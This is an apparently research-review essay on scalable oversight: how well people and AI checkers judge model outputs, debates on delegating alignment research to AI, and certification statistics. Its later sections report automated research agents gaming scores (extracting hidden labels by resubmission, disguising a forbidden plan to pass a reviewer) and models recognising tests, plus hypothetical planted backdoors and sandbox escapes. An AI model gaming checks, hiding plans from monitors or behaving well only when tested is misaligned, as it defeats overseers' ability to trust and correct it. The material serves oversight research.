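In many of the experiments so far, people set the standard of correctness, but they too can accept wrong answers or reject correct ones. Whether people can supervise models depends on how well they judge answers compared with how well the models produce them. It also depends on whether AI help improves people's judgment or just makes them agree with the AI.

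### Producing and choosing

*The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets covering common-sense questions, dialogue, summaries, reading comprehension and logical inference. Each task had one version that required writing an answer, which paid workers judged, and another that required choosing between possible answers. On ten of the datasets, at least one model beat people at writing answers but did worse than people at choosing them, and both models did so on seven.

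GPT-4 did especially badly when the wrong options differed only subtly from the right one. In one task it had to pick the right summary of a news article from four. It always succeeded when the other three summarised unrelated articles, but only 19% of the time when they summarised versions of the same article with a few names or other details changed. Random guessing would score 25%, so something about the wrong summaries must have biased its choices towards them. It may have been their style, because GPT-4 had written the wrong summaries and a person had written the right one.

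The "paradox" is a comparison between models and people. It does not mean that a model is worse at checking than at producing. When West and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write under strict constraints, such as a ten-word sentence with "soft" as its third word, it was often better at judging whether its text met the constraints than at meeting them. The tests date from mid-2023, so the models are now old.

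The image experiment comes closer to testing whether people judge better than models produce. Midjourney, an image generator, generated four pictures for each caption and succeeded if at least one matched, so its score is coverage with four samples. People then chose between two pictures generated for the same caption, one that matched it and one with a subtle mistake. OpenCLIP, a model that scores how well a picture fits a text, chose between the same pairs.

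| Source of captions | Midjourney: at least one of four pictures right | People choosing between two | OpenCLIP choosing between two |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 85% | 86% | 63% |
| PaintSkill | 80% | 99% | 71% |
| T2ICompBench | 71% | 94% | 69% |
| DrawBench | 63% | 100% | 69% |

Guessing would score 50% in the last two columns, so they are not directly comparable with the first. Even so, a person who chooses this well could pick out most of Midjourney's successes, and OpenCLIP could not. The human scores are somewhat inflated, because other people decided which picture was right and the researchers kept only the pictures those people agreed on. The scores therefore measure how much people agree with one another. That is appropriate for captions, where nearly everyone can see whether a picture matches, but we can learn little from it about questions that most people cannot answer.

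### Critiques as a form of help

On harder tasks, a model can point out possible flaws for a person to consider. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), using summaries that covered one aspect of a longer text. Reviewers listed every flaw they could find. Half of them also saw eight critiques written by a model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

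Reviewers with AI-written critiques found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. They found fault with 78% of the model's own summaries, up from 54% without help. Many of the extra flaws were minor, and reviewers might have been accepting bad criticism. To test for this, the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw. Reviewers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with critiques, compared with 27% alone. The share of their criticisms that the summary's author considered valid hardly changed (73% alone, 71% with help).

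The critiques helped, but reviewers still missed more than half of the planted flaws. The experiment compared people with and without this help, but did not test whether a reviewer using the critiques did better than someone who believed all of them.

In an OpenAI experiment on program code, critic models caught more bugs than people paid to review the code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, but they reported fewer bugs that did not exist because they rejected some of the critic's false alarms.

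### Flaws a model detects but does not explain

Reviewers had more trouble finding flaws in summaries written by larger models. The share of summaries in which they found none rose from under 15% for the weakest model to over 30% for the strongest. But larger models also wrote more helpful critiques of their own flawed summaries. This is encouraging for supervision because the help improved faster than the flaws became harder to find.

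But a model may also detect flaws that it does not put into words. Saunders and colleagues looked for such flaws by comparing three quantities:

- **Generation (G):** the average quality of a single answer.
- **Discrimination (D):** the quality of the better of two answers, as chosen by the model's own estimate of whether each contains a flaw.
- **Critique (C):** the quality of the better of two answers, as chosen by the most serious flaw in the model's written critiques, once a person has thrown out the invalid ones.

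D − G is the generation-verification gap for best-of-two selection with self-verification. C − G is the part of that benefit that remains when the model has to give reasons a person can check. If D is larger than C, the model's verdicts contain information that is missing from its critiques.

Both D and C exceeded G except where a model could not do the task at all. For summaries, D also exceeded C, by about the same amount in weak and strong models. Results on four artificial tasks were mixed. D exceeded C on 3SAT but was lower on addition and a reading test, and the gap showed no consistent trend with model size. Critiques did not clearly catch up with discrimination as models improved.

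This fits the idea that models detect flaws they do not explain. But the models learned from human-written summaries, so a model may instead be recognising the style of a writer who often makes mistakes, without detecting any particular mistake. Asking it for a better explanation would then reveal nothing. On the other hand, the comparison favours critiques, because a person filters them and nobody filters the model's verdicts. This makes the shortfall in critiques harder to dismiss where it does appear.

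### An early success and its reanalysis

Scalable oversight is the study of ways to supervise systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that progress has been limited and that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such a method in production.

One of the first experiments had promising results. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues had people answer multiple-choice questions while chatting with a model they knew to be unreliable. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and QuALITY, a reading test on stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, which was too little time to read the story.

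| Test | People alone | Model, asked directly | Model, best method | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57.2% | 57.2% | 65.6% | 75.4% |
| QuALITY | 48.6% | 59.2% | 66.9% | 76.8% |

People using the model beat both the model alone and people without it by a wide margin. The experiment was small, with 100 questions per condition and four people per test. The researchers had excluded a fifth person from each group, who had done better without help than the model did. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which let them learn when to trust the model, an advantage that a supervisor of a more capable system would not have.

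In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the conversations and found that, on MMLU, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they ended up with the wrong one. The difference was larger in a second dataset from the same research group. If people had succeeded by questioning the model closely, longer conversations might have led to better answers. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people instead answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise took the model's.

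Message counts alone are weak evidence, because hard questions probably lead to longer conversations. But a rough calculation supports the explanation. Someone who scores 57.2% on four-option questions, guessing whenever they don't know, knows about 43% of the answers. If they take the model's direct answer on the rest, and it is right 57.2% of the time, they will score about 76%. People with the model scored 75.4%, so they could have done this well on MMLU without being able to spot the model's mistakes.

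The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72%, about five points less than people achieved. Recchia and colleagues also found no link between message count and accuracy on QuALITY. Participants could check the model's answers by asking it for a quotation and searching the story for it. Both calculations assume that the model does equally well on the questions people can and cannot answer.

The distinction matters because the simple rule works only while people know things the model does not, and that advantage shrinks as models learn more.

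### Why trust is hard to beat

Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies with questions that few participants could answer from their own knowledge. Each question had two possible answers. The model was right 75% of the time, so anyone who always accepted its answer would score 75%.

With two options, rejecting the model's answer means choosing the other one. If the model is right with probability p, and the person accepts a share τ of its right answers and φ of its wrong ones, then

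person's accuracy = pτ + (1 − p)(1 − φ).

This is better than p only if

(1 − p)(1 − φ) > p(1 − τ),

which means that the person has to correct more mistakes than they introduce. With a model that is right 75% of the time, the person must reject wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which they reject right ones. If the model is right 95% of the time, the required ratio is 19. The better the model, the better a person has to be at checking before it makes sense to overrule it.

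In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave an answer, chatted with GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, which was still significantly below the model's 75%.

Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before the chat. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the arguments had no reliable overall benefit. In an analysis not planned in advance, the arguments did help when the model's own answer was wrong. Telling people about a possible £6 bonus made no difference.

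Each participant faced one question that the model got wrong, and 72 of the 192 ended up answering it correctly. The published figures imply that people rejected about 38% of the model's wrong answers and 18% of its right ones. They rejected wrong answers at about twice the rate of right ones, but needed to do so at three times the rate for half of their rejections to be correct. When people did not side with the model, it was right 59% of the time.

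These people were still useful verifiers in the sense used earlier, because they accepted right answers more often than wrong ones. About 80% of the answers they accepted were correct, a verifier gain of roughly five points. Their judgment could help a system that asked for another answer whenever a person objected, even though letting them overrule the model would give worse results than using the model alone. Some of this skill may be an artefact, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model had switched to arguing for the right answer during the chat.

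### Research that raises confidence in wrong answers

The second study gave people better conditions for checking. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, paid them $17.50 per question for 48 questions, and asked them to spend about 20 minutes researching each one online. Participants first saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, with a warning that it was usually but not always right. Half also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help people test its answer.

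| Group | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 75% |
| People with GPT-4's answer and online research | 74% |
| The same, with GPT-4's list of points to investigate | 73% |
| Ten people with online research and no AI | 73% |

After hours of paid research, people did no better than if they had accepted every answer. The list did not help either, perhaps because experts thought only about 40% of its points were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

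On average, doing research also made people more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. This was also true in the second wave of the study, despite a $15 reward for each correct answer. Confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so people learned something from their research, but not enough to change their minds. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. For example, a participant who verified one true statement in GPT-4's explanation might have trusted its conclusion more, even if another part of the explanation was wrong.

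The rise in confidence does not prove this explanation. The model may get a question wrong because online material is misleading, in which case the same material would mislead people who had never seen the model's answer. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could randomly assign people to research the same questions with or without the model's answer, then compare how far each group moved towards the wrong option.

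Seeing GPT-4's answers may have affected how well people scored. The scores of the ten people who worked without AI varied much more than those of the 106 who saw its answers. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the larger group, and two scored only 50% and 58%. However, the group without AI was small, and the researchers did not assign people to it at random. People who haven't seen the model's answer can at least make different mistakes from the model. If this group's mistakes had been unrelated to GPT-4's, the answers on which both agreed would have been right 89% of the time.

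### Giving people the cases the model is unsure about

Keeping human and AI judgments separate worked better in experiments at Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied fact-checking with 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of verdicts that agreed with that answer. Trained raters had supplied the correct labels.

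The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, individual people doing their own online research on 75.1%, and a majority vote of several people on 80.6%. Letting people overrule the AI on every sentence would therefore have lowered accuracy. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human vote. Using the human vote for those sentences and the AI for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

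This beat trusting the AI, even though people checked only 15% of the sentences. It worked because the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy, and because the sentences that were hard for the AI were not equally hard for people. The researchers chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new ones.

Jain and colleagues next gave people AI help on the uncertain sentences. They compared nine versions, which showed different parts of the fact-checker's work:

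- **Search results and selected quotations**, without any reasoning or verdict, raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. This was the only version with a reliable overall benefit. It helped when the AI's hidden verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong.
- **Reasoning and verdicts together** helped more when the AI was right but made people less accurate when it was wrong, so the overall benefit disappeared.
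- **Two opposing arguments**, one for each verdict, made no clear difference in either case.

This agrees with the second study by Recchia and colleagues, in which everyone saw the AI's conclusion before doing their research. People given evidence without a conclusion can reason from it and still judge independently.

When people voted on the uncertain sentences with the help of evidence, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, which removed 29% of the errors the AI made alone. Part of the improvement from 89.3% probably came from practice, because the assisted votes came from a later round that was open to earlier participants. In a round after that, unassisted human votes brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%. By then the evidence no longer made a measurable difference, and showing people the AI's verdict and confidence along with its reasoning made them less accurate. Help that is useful to beginners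 can therefore become harmful as they improve.

### Experts who check AI judgments

Most of these participants were not experts. *EduPanel* (2026) tested how well experts could check an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The researchers planted errors in some of the ratings and asked the experts how far they agreed with each rating. The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and to 10% of the correct ratings.

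The experts did clearly better than chance, and better than the participants in the first study by Recchia and colleagues. By the formula above, reversing the AI's verdict whenever an expert objected would have raised accuracy if the AI was right less than about 81% of the time, and lowered it if the AI was right more often. Experts who noticed an error also did not always act on it. They changed their own ratings in 21% of the cases with planted errors and 17% of those without.

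In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists compared AI and human reviews of 82 papers from the Nature family of journals. They judged GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the best human one for nearly half of the papers. The AI reviewers raised significant problems more often than the best human reviewer, but more of their points were wrong or unclear. An editor who trusted them would therefore catch more real problems but also act on more false ones. The study used the scientists' judgments as its standard, so it does not measure how often they were wrong.

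### Proposing errors and confirming them

If models are good at raising possible problems but raise too many, each problem can be checked separately. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes OSVerify, a system that does this for mathematical proofs. It is meant to save experts' time when AI produces far more proofs than they can read and few of the proofs are valid. Because losing a valid proof is a serious mistake, the system must keep at least 95% of valid proofs while rejecting as many invalid ones as possible.

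The system works in three steps:

1. A model divides the proof into parts, and divides those again.
2. It searches the whole proof and each part for possible errors, and explains why each one might invalidate the proof.
3. A separate prompt presents one proposed error at a time, along with the full proof, and asks whether the error is real and serious. The model answers 16 times.

The system rejects the proof if enough of the 16 answers confirm any single error. The comparison method asks the same model 16 times whether the whole proof is valid. The table shows the share of invalid proofs each method rejected with GPT-OSS-120B while keeping at least 95% of the valid ones.

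| Benchmark | Repeated verdicts on the whole proof | Proposing and confirming errors | The same, after training the confirmation step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (competition problems) | 38% | 70% | 90% |
| Hard2Verify (competition problems) | 69% | 85% | 83% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 36% | 58% | 62% |

On average, the untrained system sent 46% fewer invalid proofs to the experts than repeated verdicts did, and the trained system sent 57% fewer. The system makes many more calls to the model, but on FirstProof-Eval it also did better when both methods used the same amount of computation.

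Nie and colleagues argue that confirming a named error is easier than judging a whole proof, an idea that DeepSeekMath-V2's training also relied on. On FirstProof-Eval, the model's AUROC was 0.90 for deciding whether a proposed error was serious and 0.68 for deciding whether a proof was valid. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because some proposed errors may be obviously false. The higher rejection rates are better evidence, because they also count the invalid proofs in which the system missed the real error.

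How much time this saves depends on how rare valid proofs are. The number of proofs an expert must read for each valid one is one divided by the precision. If 1% of proofs were valid, an expert would read 100 proofs for each valid one without a filter. At the FirstProof-Eval error rates, that number would fall to about 68 after repeated verdicts, 45 after OSVerify and 40 after the trained version. Trusting OSVerify without expert review would be a serious mistake in this case, because about 44 of every 45 proofs it passed would be wrong.

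The benchmarks used existing labels instead of having experts check the proofs, so they measure how many proofs would reach an expert, not whether the expert would judge them correctly. They also set the rejection threshold using the valid proofs in the test itself, which a user with new problems could not do.

Nie and colleagues also ran the system with stronger models on 11 preprints in which OpenAI reported solutions to major mathematical problems. In each preprint, it found errors that OpenAI's own models had missed. Human experts confirmed the errors, although the main conclusions held after corrections. In another paper, on a number theory conjecture that had been open for more than 50 years, the system found a mistake that human readers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed.

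## What the measurements imply for checking alignment

An AI system is aligned if it does what its developers and users intend, including in situations they did not foresee. How far the measured gaps help in checking for alignment depends on what exactly someone wants to check:

- a single output, such as a proof, a program or a summary
- a piece of alignment research, such as a new training method and the evidence that it makes models more honest
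- a model's behaviour in situations it has not yet met.

Nearly all the measurements concern single outputs. Researchers could count a verifier's mistakes only because they knew, or could find out, which answers were right. Some parts of alignment research, such as code, calculations and test scores, resemble benchmark tasks. But alignment research also includes judgments about what an experiment means, and the benchmark studies did not measure how well anyone checks those.

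Developers have no answer key for checking a model's behaviour in new situations. If a model behaves well in all 10,000 situations a developer tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 (at 95% confidence), or 300 failures in a million conversations. This calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of the situations the model will meet, and nobody can draw such a sample in advance.

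### Leike's case that judging research is easier than doing it

Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI and now works at Anthropic, made the fullest case in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He wants to build an AI system that does alignment research better than people do, which he considers much easier than aligning a superintelligence directly. People could then evaluate the system's research, if this takes much less work than producing it.

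Leike argues that evaluation is easier than generation in most areas of life. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could not play in, and shoppers can compare phones they could not build. For research, he estimates that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review. He cites an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers and still agreed on 77% of decisions.

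The 77% agreement is less impressive than it looks, because committees that reject most papers will often agree by chance. If each accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would agree on 62.5% of them. At the same acceptance rate, 77% agreement means that one committee would reject 46% of the papers the other accepted. The reviews clearly contain some information and take little effort, but agreement does not show that the verdicts are right, since both committees may overlook the same flaws.

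Leike gives exceptions himself. Writing your signature is easier than telling whether a scribble is genuine, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than recognising one in encrypted data. He also names two open problems that matter more for alignment:

- Someone may have designed the work to fool the checker. For example, a malicious system could plant a hidden weakness in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who had never heard of this trick would miss it.
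- The checker may be unable to try the work out. If a program might break out of its test environment, a reviewer has to read it before running it, and rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) proposes using AI to help people evaluate difficult work. People would first train an assistant on tasks they can judge reliably, such as confirming a bug that someone has pointed out. With its help, they could judge harder tasks, such as writing a whole program, and train a better assistant on those. The first step alone could produce alignment research without any flaw that people would recognise once they saw it, but only if the assistant finds every such flaw. Leike says it is hard to know when to trust the assistant.

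The experiments support part of this plan. Nie and colleagues' system caught more invalid proofs by proposing and confirming specific errors, but reviewers with AI-written critiques still missed more than half of the planted flaws in OpenAI's summaries. The evidence does not support a general rule that checking answers is easier than producing them, because models gained almost nothing from checking their own factual answers, and errors from stronger generators were harder to spot.

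### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, who proposed the halting counterexample, thinks the properties people can easily check are often not the ones that matter most. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he says that if he researched a random object in his home, he would usually find it was worse than it needed to be in some way he had not noticed. A desk and screen may look fine in the shop but hold the user's neck at a bad angle, which causes pain only later. Because buyers don't notice such faults, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects alignment research delegated to AI to have similar hidden faults.

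Several readers objected that Wentworth was answering a different claim, since checking can be hard and still be much easier than producing. Someone who can't judge every quality of a water bottle can still see whether it leaks, and would find making one far harder. Some also thought Wentworth had misdescribed the views of Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher named in the title.

Wentworth replied that the plan of delegating a system's alignment fails if even one property necessary for human survival is hard to check. His argument does not depend on most properties being hard to check.

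Program code provides a small-scale example of how this can happen. In most of the failed trials with engineering programs, the agents' own tests left out relevant cases.

Leike and Wentworth can both be right. A verifier can greatly improve a set of answers by filtering, as Leike expects, and still miss every error of one kind, which is Wentworth's concern.

### Christiano's middle position

In a 2022 discussion of Leike's plan, Christiano wrote that good work in mathematics, physics and computer science is much easier to recognise than to produce, but that the difference is small in some other fields because everything rests on complicated judgments. He thinks alignment research includes both kinds of work.

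Wentworth answered that checking is easy in mathematics and physics because these fields have precise definitions of what they study, and that alignment does not yet have such definitions. Christiano replied that a good definition is easier to recognise than to invent.

Wentworth also argued that only a tiny fraction of the ten-page proposals that would look good to a reviewer are actually good, so a system that searches for convincing proposals will almost always find a bad one. Christiano objected that the same argument would apply to proposals written by people, however well reviewers could judge them. He expects fooling a reviewer to be easier than doing good work when the review is short, but harder when the review is long and informed critics point out flaws.

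The precision formula helps separate the two claims. Suppose that reviewers accept 90% of sound proposals and 30% of unsound ones. If one proposal in ten is sound, a quarter of those they accept will be sound. If only one in a thousand is sound, 0.3% of those they accept will be. Precision therefore depends on how often the system produces sound proposals, which is not determined by the number of possible bad ones. But Wentworth's argument becomes stronger if training rewards the system for convincing reviewers, because it will then learn to produce the unsound proposals they accept.

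The best evidence for long reviews comes from mathematics, where critics can point to a specific faulty step. Christiano similarly argues that it is very hard to tell whether a program has a security weakness, but usually easy to confirm one that somebody has found. A commenter replied that finding and fixing one weakness after another never shows that none are left.

Christiano and Leike also argue that if people cannot recognise good alignment research, human researchers are in trouble too, because nobody could convince others that a solution works. Another participant in the discussion feared that people may instead accept proposals too easily, since informal arguments often hide mistakes, as the history of cryptography shows. Recchia and colleagues' experiments give some support to this fear, because people who researched an AI's wrong answers became, on average, more confident in them.

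### Carlsmith's distinction between kinds of research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes Christiano's middle ground more specific in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He divides research by how people evaluate it:

- In "number go up" research, a score shows whether a method worked. An example is reducing how often a model cheats on a test.
- In normal science, researchers have to interpret experiments, but they can test an interpretation by making further predictions.
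- In conceptual research, people can only think and argue. Examples are working out which dangers to prepare for, or deciding whether an overall plan for safety makes sense.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about checking empirical alignment research, because people have a good record of evaluating normal science. He is more worried about conceptual research, because philosophers and political thinkers have made some progress but still disagree about basic questions after centuries of argument. He proposes automating empirical research first and using it to test better ways of evaluating the rest, such as methods for detecting when a model is misleading its supervisors.

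The differences between tasks fit this ordering. Gains were clearest in puzzles, calculations and programs, while the apparent gains in fiction depended on the judge. But fiction is only a loose analogy for conceptual research, which the benchmark studies do not test directly.

Carlsmith also separates judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. A scientist often trusts a colleague's result partly because she knows the colleague is careful and honest. With an AI system, similar evidence might come from its behaviour on related tasks or from looking inside the model. Most of the measured gaps leave out such evidence, because the verifier sees only the question and the answer. They may therefore understate what a supervisor with good evidence about the process could achieve. But this evidence is hard to get, and a deceptive system could interfere with it.

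### Automated researchers with a score to improve

In April 2026, Anthropic researchers published a test of automated alignment research on a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model labels examples, and a stronger model learns from the labels, mistakes included. The weak model plays the part of people supervising a system more capable than themselves. The measure of success is

performance gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with true labels − teacher's accuracy),

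where the student is the strong model trained with the teacher's help. This is a different quantity from the generation-verification gap. If the teacher scored 60% and training on true labels gave 80%, a student at 70% would have recovered half of the gap.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The student had to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. Each copy received a different vague starting point, and the copies could share code and findings. They recovered 97% of the gap in five days, with 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. Two human researchers had recovered 23% after seven days, but they only tuned four existing methods, while the copies could invent new ones.

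Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method also worked on two new tasks, recovering 94% of the gap in judging mathematics and 47% in judging code. Another leading method recovered 75% in mathematics but worsened the results on code.

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it could ignore the teacher.
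- In programming, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. They also worked out which model had written each solution and which models tended to be right.
- Some trained models from many random starting points, kept the one that happened to score best, and used it to train the next.
- Some extracted the hidden labels. An agent would change its prediction for one example, submit the results again and see whether the score rose.

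None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries. But the agents could submit without limit, so even without cheating they had many chances to find a method that happened to suit this test set. The results on mathematics and code are therefore better evidence than the 97%.

Wen and colleagues then tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The model's score rose by half a point, which was within random variation. The idea had recovered 78% of the gap on the small models but was not the agents' best, and the team tried only a simple way of obtaining the larger model's own judgments. The trial therefore does not show that the approach fails at scale, but a high score on small models did not guarantee a useful method.

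The researchers say that understanding and checking the agents' ideas took them far less time than coming up with those ideas would have. This is one of the few direct reports that alignment research was easier to check than to produce, but they did not measure the time or say how often their checks were wrong. They also used true labels to calculate the score. People supervising a system on questions they cannot answer would not have such labels, so they could not use this score to tell whether a method had worked.

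### The follow-up on ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a broader test, in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. These included deception, power seeking, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours, and each method had about 30 minutes of training time on one processor.

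Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated

share of safety gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

and combined the results with a geometric mean. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would therefore score zero, where an ordinary average would give it 53%. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly reduced a model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

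The share of the gap closed by the best methods ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flawed measure of success. Three further checks suggest that the improvements extended beyond particular tests. For all ten failures, the top method improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and almost always did better in audits with Petri, a tool in which one model tests another in simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over reliably.

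The agents also beat proposals from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures for which people had submitted ideas. The comparison favored the agents because each person had up to eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing its score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores also overstates the winner's performance. On deception, the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap on average and the human proposals 20%, but the best human proposal came much closer to the agents' average.

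A monitoring model flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, agents resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score. In others, they imitated the benchmark's format in the training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past a reviewer. No flagged attempt became a reported method. The true rate could be higher, because the monitor relied partly on agents describing their intentions in their written reasoning.

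In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, it had used about 2,400 examples to close 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But here the agent was optimising the Petri score, so the audit was no longer an independent check.

These studies show that AI agents can improve measured alignment when someone supplies good measures. Chen and colleagues point out that they used benchmarks to determine whether each method worked, so that step did not rely on fallible human judgment. People still had to decide whether the benchmarks captured the behaviour they cared about. Anthropic acknowledges that some failures may be too rare or too new to have a benchmark, and that the researchers did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training.

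### When human judgment is systematically wrong

Three months before the follow-up, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the British government's AI Security Institute argued in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that the most important parts of alignment research lack such measures. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to show that the next is safe, and warn that it could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if no agent deliberately sabotages the work.

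The concern here is "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding what a test result implies about a model's behaviour after release. Developers cannot safely put an advanced system in a position to cause a catastrophe to see what it does, so they have to rely on substitutes such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models.

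Evidence of alignment is hard to combine when the studies share weaknesses. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being misaligned, and it passes ten studies that an aligned model always passes and a misaligned one passes half the time. If the studies are independent, the chance of misalignment falls to about 0.005%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption, which would let a misaligned model pass them all. The chance of misalignment is then about 0.5%, a hundred times higher, even if the studies contain no other mistakes.

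Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI research to be harder to catch than errors in human research. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AI systems may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for, produce more work than people can read, and repeat one another's errors because they share training data. In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose a mistake, but in alignment a developer might discover it only after releasing a dangerous system.

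Several measurements fit the argument made by Bowkis and colleagues. Models trained against a faulty verifier learned to exploit some of its faults, and several language models often accepted the same wrong answer. But Bowkis and colleagues did not test their argument experimentally, and nobody has measured whether reviewers miss more errors in AI-written alignment research than in human-written research.

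Leike partly agrees. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he reports that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite working on them for much of 2025. He says that aligning systems whose actions people no longer understand is an unsolved problem. But he expects people to be able to read and understand the work of a human-level automated researcher, which he thinks could then tackle the harder problem. He also lists areas where progress is already measurable, including weak-to-strong supervision. In reply to a similar worry about shared errors, he said that people would keep evaluating the important results for some time, and that most small judgment calls in research matter little.

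### Improving a selection and certifying a model

Whether a check is good enough depends on its purpose, even when it clearly works. Suppose 5% of a hypothetical pool of 1,000 models are misaligned. A check passes 90% of the aligned models and catches 61% of the misaligned ones, the same average rates Luo and colleagues found when agents tested their own programs. It passes 855 of the 950 aligned models and about 20 of the 50 misaligned ones, so 2.2% of the models that pass are misaligned.

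This is a good result for selection. If the pool consisted of answers instead of models, filtering would remove more than half of the errors among the answers a user received. But someone certifying a model has to meet a fixed standard, and lowering the risk may still leave them far short of it. A mistake in certification can also do more harm than a wrong answer to one question, which is usually limited in its effects, because a developer may run the wrongly certified model in millions of conversations.

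The next table shows how the result depends on the share of models that are misaligned before the check. The last column gives the share of misaligned models the check would have to catch so that at most one in 1,000 of the models that pass is misaligned, assuming it still passes 90% of the aligned ones.

| Misaligned before the check | Misaligned among those passed | Detection rate needed for one in 1,000 |
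|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 2.2% | 98.3% |
| 0.5% | 0.2% | 82% |

Researchers can measure how often a model's benchmark answers are correct, but nobody knows what share of future AI systems will be aligned before any check is applied. Even a check with known error rates would therefore not establish how safe the systems that pass it are.

The detection rate is hard to establish as well. To show with 95% confidence that a check catches at least 98.3% of misaligned models, a developer would have to test it on about 175 models known to be misaligned, and it would have to catch every one. Researchers can deliberately train models to misbehave, but these may be easier to catch than models that became misaligned by accident. None of the benchmark studies of generation-verification gaps included a model that was trying to deceive its checker.

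A model that can tell when it is being tested might behave well only during tests. Leike reports early signs that Anthropic's models sometimes recognised tests. For Claude Opus 4.5, the company found and removed a dataset that had caused much of this recognition, and the resulting model was less likely to recognise tests and less misaligned. He estimates that test recognition accounts for only a small part of the measured improvement in Anthropic's models, and says he cannot speak for other companies' models.
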